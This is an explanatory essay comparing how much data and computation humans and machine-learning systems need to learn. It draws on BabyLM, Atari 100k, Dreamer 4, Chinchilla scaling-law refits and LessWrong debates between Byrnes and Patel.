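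The human figure is rough. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites an estimate of 50 million words by the age of five, while recordings of children under four suggest only a few million words a year. But an error of a few times is small compared with a factor of 100,000.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a fair comparison should include what children see. It assumes that each of the eye's million nerve fibres carries about 10 bits a second, a rate that researchers measured in guinea pigs. A second eye adds only about 20%, because the two views overlap. Over the 2 × 10⁸ seconds that a child is awake before turning 12, this gives

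1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 2 × 10⁸ seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A text corpus of 40 trillion tokens holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits if each token carries 4 bits of information, so the child has received about 15 times as much. The post revises an earlier calculation by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Bits per second per nerve fibre | Tokens in the corpus | Bits per token | Visual input relative to text |
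|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (LeCun) | 10 trillion | 16, as stored | 170 times |
| 80 (LeCun) | 40 trillion | 16, as stored | 43 times |
| 10 | 40 trillion | 16, as stored | 4 times |
| 10 | 40 trillion | 4, after compression | 15 times |

Patel also considers the senses, but estimates that they add up to only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 4 bits per token, the post's figure equals 600 trillion tokens by age 12, which is 6,000 times 100 billion, a number within Patel's range.

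Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, 100 billion tokens is about 260 a second, while the post's bits convert to 3 million a second. Patel does not explain his conversion. Dreamer 4, a video model described below, falls between the two, with 256 tokens per frame and 20 frames a second, or about 5,000 tokens a second. But each of its tokens is a list of continuous numbers that can hold much more information than a text token. Designers choose what a visual token contains, so a ratio between visual tokens and text tokens has no fixed meaning.

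The retina partly compresses the visual signal before it reaches the optic nerve, but the signal is still redundant because one moment looks much like the next. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives some 700 million bits and learns almost nothing from them. The post notes that it doesn't correct for this redundancy. One commenter starts instead from an estimate that all the senses together gather 10⁹ bits a second, about 80 times the post's rate for vision, but would want to remove the redundancy before using that figure.

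Lifetimes of game play are also hard to count. The post calculates from the training set-up that AlphaStar played itself for about 13,300 years of game time, or about 420 lifetimes of 32 years. Cotra's figure is 10,000 lifetimes. Using 420 instead would reduce the multiplier that AlphaStar implies for the lifetime anchor from 100,000 to about 4,000.

### Blind and deafblind people

Byrnes objects in a comment on the post that even a correct count of sensory bits would not show that the bits matter for intelligence. People who are deafblind or blind from birth are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need the missing sense. Patel makes a similar argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words, which makes the gap in language data even wider.

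Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data. If so, a blind child receives roughly 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, about a seventh of the text corpus, while a sighted child receives 15 times the corpus. But the post also includes a guess that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together supply as much data as vision. In that case, a blind child would still receive about 15 times the corpus. The argument therefore depends on an uncertain figure for the other senses, and neither Byrnes nor Patel cites a study of blind people's abilities.

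The argument is still a good reason not to treat 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits as the amount of data that human intelligence requires. It is a weaker reason to ignore the senses altogether, since a deafblind person learns by touching things, moving around and dealing with other people. Byrnes also argues that a comparison that counts a child's vision should count the images that frontier models train on in addition to text.

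### Taking away people's priors

People already know a lot about a new game before playing it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, and takes a key to a door. They then redrew the graphics to hide particular cues, leaving the layout and the shortest route unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version, and nobody was told the goal.

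| What the version hid or changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects looked like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Platforms and ladders all looked different from one another | 7.6 | 14.8 |
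| Decoy blocks hid which things were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues about objects | 20 | 40 |

Very general knowledge was the most useful, with knowing that distinct things are worth investigating helping more than knowing what a key is for. In the last version people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up before finishing that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Because of these dropouts, the average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

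To compare people with a machine, Dubey and colleagues used a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 when the graphics were disguised. A learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million for either version. Disguising the graphics reduced the human advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600. If people slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the larger game, the advantage would fall to about 120.

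The visual priors explain a factor of 2 to 11 out of 1,300. The remainder doesn't measure how much better people's learning method is, because people kept many other priors, such as knowing that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left, and that games have goals. When the researchers rotated the larger game by 90 degrees or reversed its controls, people took about 3 minutes instead of 1.8. The researchers also made a harder version with hidden objects, reversed gravity and scrambled keys, which they struggled to finish themselves despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

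The program also started with some built-in assumptions. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Its scores are averages over only the five runs that succeeded, so they overstate its performance. Dubey and colleagues counted interactions, not computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 3,000 key presses a minute, a brain performs about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per key press, probably far more than the program's small network.

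Commenters on the LessWrong post mention the reverse experiment, in which researchers programmed ideas about objects, physics, agents and goals into a system. The system learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people. One commenter objects that it was not a deep learning system. The experiment still shows that good priors can make a fairly ordinary learning method fast, though people had to supply the priors.

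How to count human priors depends on where they come from. Because the genome is far too small to specify every synapse, Patel thinks evolution more likely supplied the settings and goals of learning. On that view, most priors come from experience, so a fair count of a player's data would include childhood. But Dubey and colleagues cite studies showing that infants as young as two months have a basic notion of objects, the most valuable prior in the game. Babies are either born with that notion or learn it from very little data.

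Priors can also mislead people. In another of the team's games, a robot could walk straight to a princess or explore an area with hidden rewards. People assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected nearly four times as much reward as they did.

### Language models trained on a child's number of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2023, requires entrants to train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The standard text collection is about 29% conversations with children, and the rest includes children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of the third edition also limited training to ten passes over the text.

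One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. In Bazin and colleagues' comparison of results from several years, the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers about 90% of the time, and pooling their judgements raises this to 96%.

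The data gap looks small on this test. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries did about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. Training on more text than a child encounters therefore does little to improve basic grammar. But the entries fell well short of both people and the Llama model on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and models of this kind are also well behind children at working out what a speaker implies.

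They also do badly on some grammar. Linguists have long argued that children learn certain constructions, such as questions formed from complicated statements, from very few examples. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a test of such constructions and was barely above chance on forming questions. Training on 50 million words didn't help with questions, although children have adult-like grammar after hearing about that many.

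How much data a model needs to match a person therefore depends on the skill. Training on 10 million words brings a model most of the way to human performance on most of BLiMP. For forming questions, these results don't provide a ratio of model to human data needs, because more data within the human range brought no improvement.

Priors were not equal in these experiments. The models began with random parameters, whereas a child has inherited a brain and spent years seeing and handling the things that people talk about. Some popular explanations of children's advantage have also done poorly in the contest:

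- **Order of difficulty.** Many teams presented simple text first, but this has rarely helped. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), on the first edition, credits one such method with a significant gain and finds more consistent gains from changes to architecture and training objectives.
- **Speech to children.** Bazin and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using more of it. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of it did as well on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.
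- **Pictures.** No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' own models for text with images, and the only one in 2025 did worse than they did. The image features that the organisers supplied may be partly to blame.
- **Feedback.** A category that let a larger model correct the learner produced lower scores, in general, than plain text did. (The teacher had itself trained on far more text, so the data were not really limited.)

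Things that failed to help models may still help children. Bazin and colleagues take the result on children's speech as a sign that models and children learn differently. Wilcox and other organisers of the contest (2025) accept that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human amount of data, but say the models don't yet do so by cognitively plausible means. GPT-BERT, for example, learns partly by filling in missing words using the text on both sides.

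The models also reread everything up to ten times, while a child hears a sentence once. The organisers of earlier editions defended this by saying that people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers gave no evidence for this.

But the models used very little computation. The 2025 version of GPT-BERT for the larger category has about 120 million parameters and trained on 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. By the identity for training FLOP, this took 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ for each word in the dataset. A five-year-old who has heard 50 million words has lived about three seconds for each one, or 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP if the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The child has therefore used about 250,000 times more computation per word, though much of it was for seeing, moving and other things besides language.

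BabyLM is therefore a fair test of what small models can learn from 100 million words, but weaker evidence of what is possible with a brain's resources. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports a strong correlation between training FLOP and scores. The correlation disappeared from the text-only categories in 2025, after the organisers limited the number of passes through the training data. All the entries were still far smaller than a brain, so this doesn't settle whether much larger models would do better. In the 100-million-word category, no 2025 entry beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner. The evidence so far has been mostly about English. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces that the 2026 edition will add Dutch and Chinese.

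### Two hours of Atari

Machines do much better against people in the Atari 100k benchmark. A program gets 100,000 moves, about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Its score is

(program's score − random play) ÷ (human score − random play)

so 1 means human level. The human scores come from a professional player, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes. According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the player could practise only under the same limit on experience.

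*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The program learns a model of how each game responds to moves and uses it to search ahead before moving. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games.

The mean overstates the program's lead because more than half of the total comes from three games, *Breakout* (13.8 times the human level), *Demon Attack* (12.4 times) and *Asterix* (7.4 times). In *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore, the program reached 0.1% of the human level, and in *Freeway* it scored zero. The LessWrong post counts nine games in which the human player beat every program in Wang and colleagues' table, and most of them require exploration or long-term planning.

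Of these experiments, this one came closest to giving the human and the program equal game experience. The human still had the advantage of a lifetime of seeing and acting, while the program started from scratch. The program's lead in 15 games is good evidence that current algorithms can learn fast, reactive games from very little data. Its losses are harder to interpret, because they came in games where knowing what a key or a maze is would help most.

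EfficientZero V2 gets more out of its data by reusing it many times. For each new move, it makes one training update on a batch of 256 stored positions, so each position is used about 256 times on average, and two hours of play provide roughly 500 hours of replay. It also simulates 16 possible continuations before each move, and repeats the search on old positions to update its choice of moves.

Byrnes doesn't think replay should count as a saving when comparing machines with people. Someone replaying a chess game in their head takes in little else, so the replay uses time they could have spent on new experience. He considers the 500 hours as much a part of understanding the program as the two hours. Another commenter suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which Byrnes finds implausible. The post cites replay in the hippocampus, a brain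 region important for memory, as a sign that brains do something similar.

A program can replay its experience more without using more computation than a brain, because its network is small. *Mixture-of-World Models* describes another program that averages 110% of the human level and trains for about 3.5 hours per game on Nvidia 4090 graphics cards. At a peak of roughly 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, that is about 10¹⁸ FLOP per card. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in two hours of play. By this rough comparison, a program can match a person's average score after the same amount of play with similar or less computation, at least in simple games.

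### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft is a much larger world, and finding a diamond in it requires a long series of tasks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, the first program to find one from scratch without human examples. Every trained copy found diamonds within 100 million time steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at the game's 20 steps a second.

Unlike its predecessor, Dreamer 4 had to learn Minecraft without playing it, from 2,541 hours of recorded human play (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It first learned to predict the video, then practised inside its own predictions. In 1,000 test games of an hour each, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced people take about 20 minutes to find a diamond.

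Dreamer 4 did far better than an earlier system, VPT, with about a hundredth of the data. VPT had learned from 270,000 hours of online video and rarely got beyond making sticks. The experiment doesn't show how much data Dreamer 4 needs relative to people, because the 20 minutes is how long skilled players take to find a diamond, not how long they took to learn. People also learn by playing the game, which Dreamer 4 could not do.

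When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' key presses for only 100 hours of the recordings, the model still predicted the effects of actions 85% or 100% as well as it did with all the key presses, depending on the measure. A learner may therefore need much less experience of acting than of watching.

Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent that started from Gemma 3, a model with broad knowledge from the web, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Dreamer 4 did better without that knowledge, so a good model of the game helped more than broad knowledge did. However, the researchers labelled rewards for 20 tasks and gave Dreamer 4 the order of tasks that leads to a diamond, a sequence that a human beginner would have to work out or look up.

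Hafner and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU-v5p chips. They don't give a total in FLOP, but this is a lot of hardware for 2,541 hours of experience. Dreamer 4 could also generate unlimited imagined play in addition to the recordings.

### Learning a further skill, and learning within a prompt

Most of these experiments train the machine from scratch. People rarely learn anything that way after infancy, and developers often start from a trained model. The LessWrong post describes a person learning to drive in 30 hours as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of other training.

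Patel replies that models are still inefficient after their general education. AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, but a common training method has a model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. He also says people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas robots still can't do complex, open-ended work after millions of hours of demonstrations.

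Patel counts a teenager's whole life as experience relevant to driving and still finds a gap of three to four orders of magnitude between people and machines. Figures in the LessWrong post allow a check. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its driving software, or about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour, 3,600 times as much. Waymo's 200 million autonomous miles are only about 70 times as much, though the company also trains on billions of simulated miles. The companies may not have needed, or even used, all of those miles.

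The same caution applies to Patel's other examples. They show how much data companies choose to use, and a company with plenty of data and money has little reason to find the minimum it needs. Still, the examples make it unlikely that priors explain the whole gap between people and machines, because a model that has read much of the internet also has priors, at least for programming.

A trained model can also learn within a prompt, with no change to its parameters. A language model can often use a new notation after seeing one example, or an unfamiliar software tool after reading its instructions. This looks much like human learning from a few examples, but the post gives no measurements, and the model doesn't retain what it learned once the prompt is gone.

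Models also need a great deal of data before they can learn from prompts. Charpentier and colleagues wanted to test BabyLM models by prompting them, which would have taken less computation than further training, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn this way. They cite research in which the necessary circuits formed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. By Patel's count, that is at least 12 times as many words as a person encounters before adulthood.

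### Byrnes's reply with the data held fixed

Byrnes is confident that no existing general-purpose learning algorithm would drive as well as a person if it were given the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If any known algorithm could do this, he argues, somebody would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He says this was his argument, and accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving with Waymo's data.

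The post's author agrees that a few ideas are missing, mainly about learning a world model that carries over to new situations, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer, which could explain why nobody has done it. Byrnes had anticipated this answer and doesn't think size or cost is the obstacle.

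Byrnes is right that no one has demonstrated such an algorithm, and the BabyLM results on forming questions fit his view. The Atari results count against a general version of it, since a machine with the same two hours of play and weaker priors won more than half of the games. His inference from the absence of an AI learner driver is also weaker than it looks, because a company would have to pay to simulate 18 years of life at a very large scale before finding out whether the method worked. Training one model with both a child's experience and a brain's computation would distinguish the effect of a worse algorithm from that of less computation. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, five years of childhood would take about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model.

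## Scaling laws and the exchange of data for size and computation

Machines may need more data than people because their algorithms are worse, or because they do less computation on each experience. Scaling laws help separate these explanations for language models because they give the rate at which a developer can exchange data for a larger model or for more passes through the same text. They also matter for forecasts of computation, since the identity for training FLOP implies that a learner that needs a tenth of the distinct tokens saves no computation if it has to be ten times larger or make ten passes through them.

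### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.
- N is the number of parameters.
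- D is the number of training tokens, with no repeats.
- E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text.

The exponents a and b determine how quickly the last two terms shrink. When a is 0.34, doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 21%.

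In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been making models too large for their data. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times larger that was trained with about the same amount of computation.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found errors in the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues. They recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a chart, and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the exponents. Even unrounded, the original constants imply that the best use of computation is about 70 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave about 20, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, and the refit also gives about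 20.

| Constant | Original fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 |

### The most data that size can save

A larger model reaches a given loss with less data. To find the limit of this saving, start with a model that is compute-optimal, meaning that no other split of the same FLOP between parameters and tokens gives a lower loss. Since training takes 6ND FLOP, a 1% increase in N costs as much as a 1% increase in D. At the optimum, both must reduce the loss equally:

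a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they equal (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the number of parameters grow without limit. The size term vanishes, so the data term alone can be as large as the two were together. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that gives the same loss as before, then

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The saving is 8.5-fold with the original exponents and 7.1-fold with the refitted ones. Changing either refitted exponent by one standard error keeps the saving between 6.6-fold and 7.8-fold.

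More recent fits give similar answers. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to models of up to 600 million parameters. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, raised the sum of the size and data terms to an extra power, because the original formula is off by several percent when a model is very large or very small for its data. The extra power cancels out in the derivation, so the expression for the limit is unchanged. They fitted their formula to their own training runs and to another team's runs, Farseer.

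| Fit | a | b | Largest saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5 times |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |
| Chinchilla formula, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |

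A model that is larger by a finite factor s saves less:

D/D′ = [1 + (b/a)(1 − s^(−a))]^(1/b)

With the refitted exponents, the costs and savings are as follows.

| Parameters | Data needed | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times more | 1.7 times less | 1.1 times more |
| 10 times more | 3.5 times less | 2.9 times more |
| 20 times more | 4.1 times less | 4.8 times more |
| 100 times more | 5.3 times less | 19 times more |
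| 1,000 times more | 6.3 times less | 160 times more |

Training FLOP rise in every row, as they must when the starting model already makes the best use of computation. So if a learner needs less data because it is larger, it needs more computation to train.

### Whether size explains the human advantage

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this limit to argue that the brain's larger size can't account for human data efficiency. The popular explanation he rejects treats synapses like parameters. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses and frontier models, by his estimate, have about 5 trillion parameters, so models one or two orders of magnitude larger might learn as efficiently as people. But Patel argues that even infinite size would cut the data requirement only about tenfold, while people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than models. He concludes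 that people are on a different scaling curve.

Patel's arithmetic is right for a compute-optimal model, as is his claim that changing the constants makes little difference. If a and b were equal, the data saving would be limited to a factor of 2^(1/b), so a 100,000-fold saving would require exponents of about 0.06. None of the fitted exponents is close to that. At the 20-fold difference in size that he assumes, the refit gives only about a 4-fold saving.

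The LessWrong post on sample efficiency takes the opposing view, that the brain looks data-efficient partly because it is so large. It compares the brain's 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, a 15-fold difference. The post argues that evolution could add synapses by using more energy, but a lifetime strictly limits experience, so the brain ended up with far more synapses for its data than a developer would choose. That may well be how the brain evolved, but a 15-fold difference in size reduces the data needed by a factor of just under 4. This would shrink a 100,000-fold gap in words only to about 26,000-fold, so size explains only a small part of the brain's data efficiency in language.

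The size argument is stronger for models that are small relative to their training data. In Llama 3 8B, for example, most of the reducible loss comes from the model's limited size. The refit implies that a model of unlimited size could match Llama 3 8B's loss with roughly 170 times less text. To match the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which is much closer to compute-optimal, it would need about 11 times less.

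This effect has no upper limit. A model of fixed size can't get below a loss of E + A/N^a however much data it sees, while a larger model can with a finite amount. This matters for the post's other example, self-driving cars. Tesla's in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and the brain has more than a thousand times as many synapses. If driving follows a law of the same form, a small network could need almost any multiple of a person's driving experience, even with an equally good learning algorithm. Nobody has published such a law for driving, so this is only a possible explanation, but it makes the car companies' mileage weak evidence about algorithms. The limit of about 3 to 14 still applies to frontier language models if they are near the compute-optimal point.

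### How far the formula stretches

A person who has heard 200 million words and has 10¹⁴ synapses has heard about two words per million synapses. The lowest ratios in Besiroglu and colleagues' data were just under 0.4 tokens per parameter, about 200,000 times higher. Even at those ratios, the formula failed for five runs, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of the main fit.

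The reason is probably overfitting, where a model memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. The formula has no term for this, so a larger model always has a lower predicted loss. When Kim and colleagues trained ordinary models on a fixed 200 million tokens, the model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than the one with 600 million. Larger models did steadily better again when they used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. The size term then shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, much faster than in the Chinchilla formula. They estimate that a model of unlimited size, trained this way, would need 2.29 times less data than the best ordinary recipe.

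The exponents thus depend on the training method. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can change a study's conclusions significantly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on splitting computation between model size and data holds up well. These results are compatible because that advice concerns models near the middle of the fitted range, while a brain-like learner is at an extreme edge.

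Loss is also a poor measure of what people are good at. Taken literally, the refit implies that a model with 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 200 million tokens would do no better than one with about 50 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens, a tiny model by current standards. People understand far more than such a model, but they are not especially good at guessing the next word, and according to the LessWrong post, language models from 2022 were already better at it. The ratio of 100,000 is therefore not a ratio at equal loss, which is what the formula gives.

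The limit is good evidence that enlarging a standard language model won't give it a person's data efficiency. It is much weaker evidence about the brain, which may have a different prior, learning rule or exponents. A method could also be more data-efficient without changing the exponents. Under the refit, dividing the constant B by 10 and changing nothing else would reduce the data needed to reach a given value of the data term by a factor of 10^(1/0.366), or about 540.

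### Repeating the data

The simplest way to do more computation on the same text is to train on it again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, or passes through the data. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens, and another of the same size on one pass through 178 billion. The first finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. Both runs used the same number of FLOP, so repetition reduced the data needed by about three quarters but didn't reduce the computation.

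Further passes add less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues count how many fresh tokens would be worth as much as the repeated ones:

effective tokens = U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

where U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of extra passes. Four passes are worth about 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. Pushing a small dataset to its limit takes a great deal of computation. With 100 million tokens, the best loss came from using 20 to 60 times more parameters and epochs than a compute-optimal single pass, at a cost of about 7,000 times more FLOP.

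Later studies found that the limit on how much repetition can add depends on the model and the dataset. Qin and colleagues' fit puts this limit at about four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Extending their formula to 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens lowers the limit to about a quarter of the original text. These values are far outside the range of their experiments, but the result suggests that frontier developers would gain less from repeating text than small experiments imply.

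Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a repeated token is worth more when there are more tokens per parameter, while Qin and colleagues found that it is worth less. Chai and Xiong read the value of a repeat directly from measured single-pass runs. Qin and colleagues inferred it from a fitted formula, in which a small error in loss can become a large error in effective data. The direct method seems more reliable, though the largest model in that comparison had only 361 million parameters.

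Both studies are evidence against a simple version of the size argument. Chai and Xiong found that when the text is fixed, larger models overfit after fewer passes, from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. For 500 million distinct tokens, their fit predicts that loss is lowest with 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and that more computation than this makes the model worse. A brain-sized network trained this way would overfit almost immediately.

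But they used a single training method. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) modelled overfitting as an extra term in the loss and found that strong weight decay reduced its coefficient by about 70%. They also concluded that past a certain number of passes over the data, computation is better used to train a larger model.

### Other ways to buy data with computation

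Kim and colleagues went furthest in ignoring the cost of computation. Their 5.17-fold saving is an extrapolation to unlimited size and an unlimited number of models, but they also trained an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models whose averaged predictions were 3.75 times as data-efficient as the ordinary recipe. If each made 16 passes, as the team's rule of thumb suggests, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A compute-optimal single pass over the same 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶, roughly 11,000 times less. (The comparison is not at equal loss, since the ensemble is much the better predictor.)

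Some of the extra computation is needed only during training. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained on a mixture of real text and text generated by an ensemble of eight models of the same size, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. In another experiment, an existing 3-billion-parameter model was trained further on mathematical text. Eight copies, trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged, scored 40.6% on a set of mathematics tests, while one copy trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The reported gain in data efficiency is 17.5-fold, but part of it came from better settings. With the original settings, 4 billion tokens gave 30.6%, and a smaller batch size alone raised this to 34.5%.

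Another approach is to have a model write new text based on the old. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found pairs of related documents in a dataset, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. They trained a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, then used it to generate new text from the whole dataset. The method uses no stronger model as a teacher, so the new text can draw only on what the model learned from the original data.

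One experiment compared three versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, each trained on 200 billion tokens. The first reread 10 billion real tokens 20 times, the second mixed the same real text with 75 billion synthetic tokens, and the third had 200 billion distinct real tokens. Adding the synthetic text improved test scores 42% as much as adding the extra real text. In a larger experiment with a trillion training tokens, the figure was 48%, but the researchers ran out of distinct real text, so the third model had less than ten times as much of it as the others, compared with 20 times in the smaller experiment.

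If benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, as they tend to, 42% of the benefit of 20 times more text is equivalent to the benefit of about 3.5 times more. The comparison matches the number of tokens used in the final training run but leaves out the compute used to make the synthetic text. Generating 75 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, an eighth of the compute for the main run, and the team also had to train the model that generated them. In the smaller experiment, about 15% of synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of real ones.

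Even combined, these methods fall well short of closing the gap between the number of words that models and humans learn from. Unlimited model size would reduce the data needed by a factor of 7, unlimited repetition of the data by 16, and Kim and colleagues' improvements by 5.17. Multiplying these gives a factor of about 600, which is a generous estimate because it assumes that all three reach their ceilings at once. If the gap is a factor of 100,000, a factor of about 170 would remain unexplained even with unlimited computation.

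### Saving data and computation at once

Better priors can reduce both. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained language models on patterns unrelated to language. The patterns came from cellular automata, which are grids in which each cell changes according to a rule about its neighbours. Each training sequence used a new random rule on a 12-by-12 grid, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier part of the sequence to predict how the grid would develop. The researchers discarded sequences that a file-compression program could shrink too easily, because those were too simple.

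After 164 million tokens of automata data, the models trained on ordinary text, code or mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter model needed 1.6 times fewer tokens, including the synthetic ones, to match the final performance of a normally trained model of the same size. It therefore also needed about 1.6 times fewer FLOP. Its final perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, was about 6% lower. Replacing the automata data with 1.6 billion tokens of real text worked less well, so the benefit didn't come simply from extra training.

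Most of what carried over was in the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. This fits the idea that training on the automata gave the model a general habit of inferring rules from context. Reasoning test scores improved modestly. For example, the share of problems the model solved in 32 attempts on one set of school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

A factor of 1.6 is small compared with the human advantage, but the experiment shows that current training could make better use of both data and computation. The speed-up rose from 1.3 to 1.6 as the models grew from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

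### One graphics card or thousands

Byrnes expects far larger savings of this kind. He guesses that human-level AI working at human speed will need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even for training from scratch. The LessWrong post's author thinks training will probably need at least a thousand times the computing power of the best such card, but is less sure about running a finished model, which might fit on one card. If Byrnes is right, governments couldn't control the technology by restricting access to data centres.

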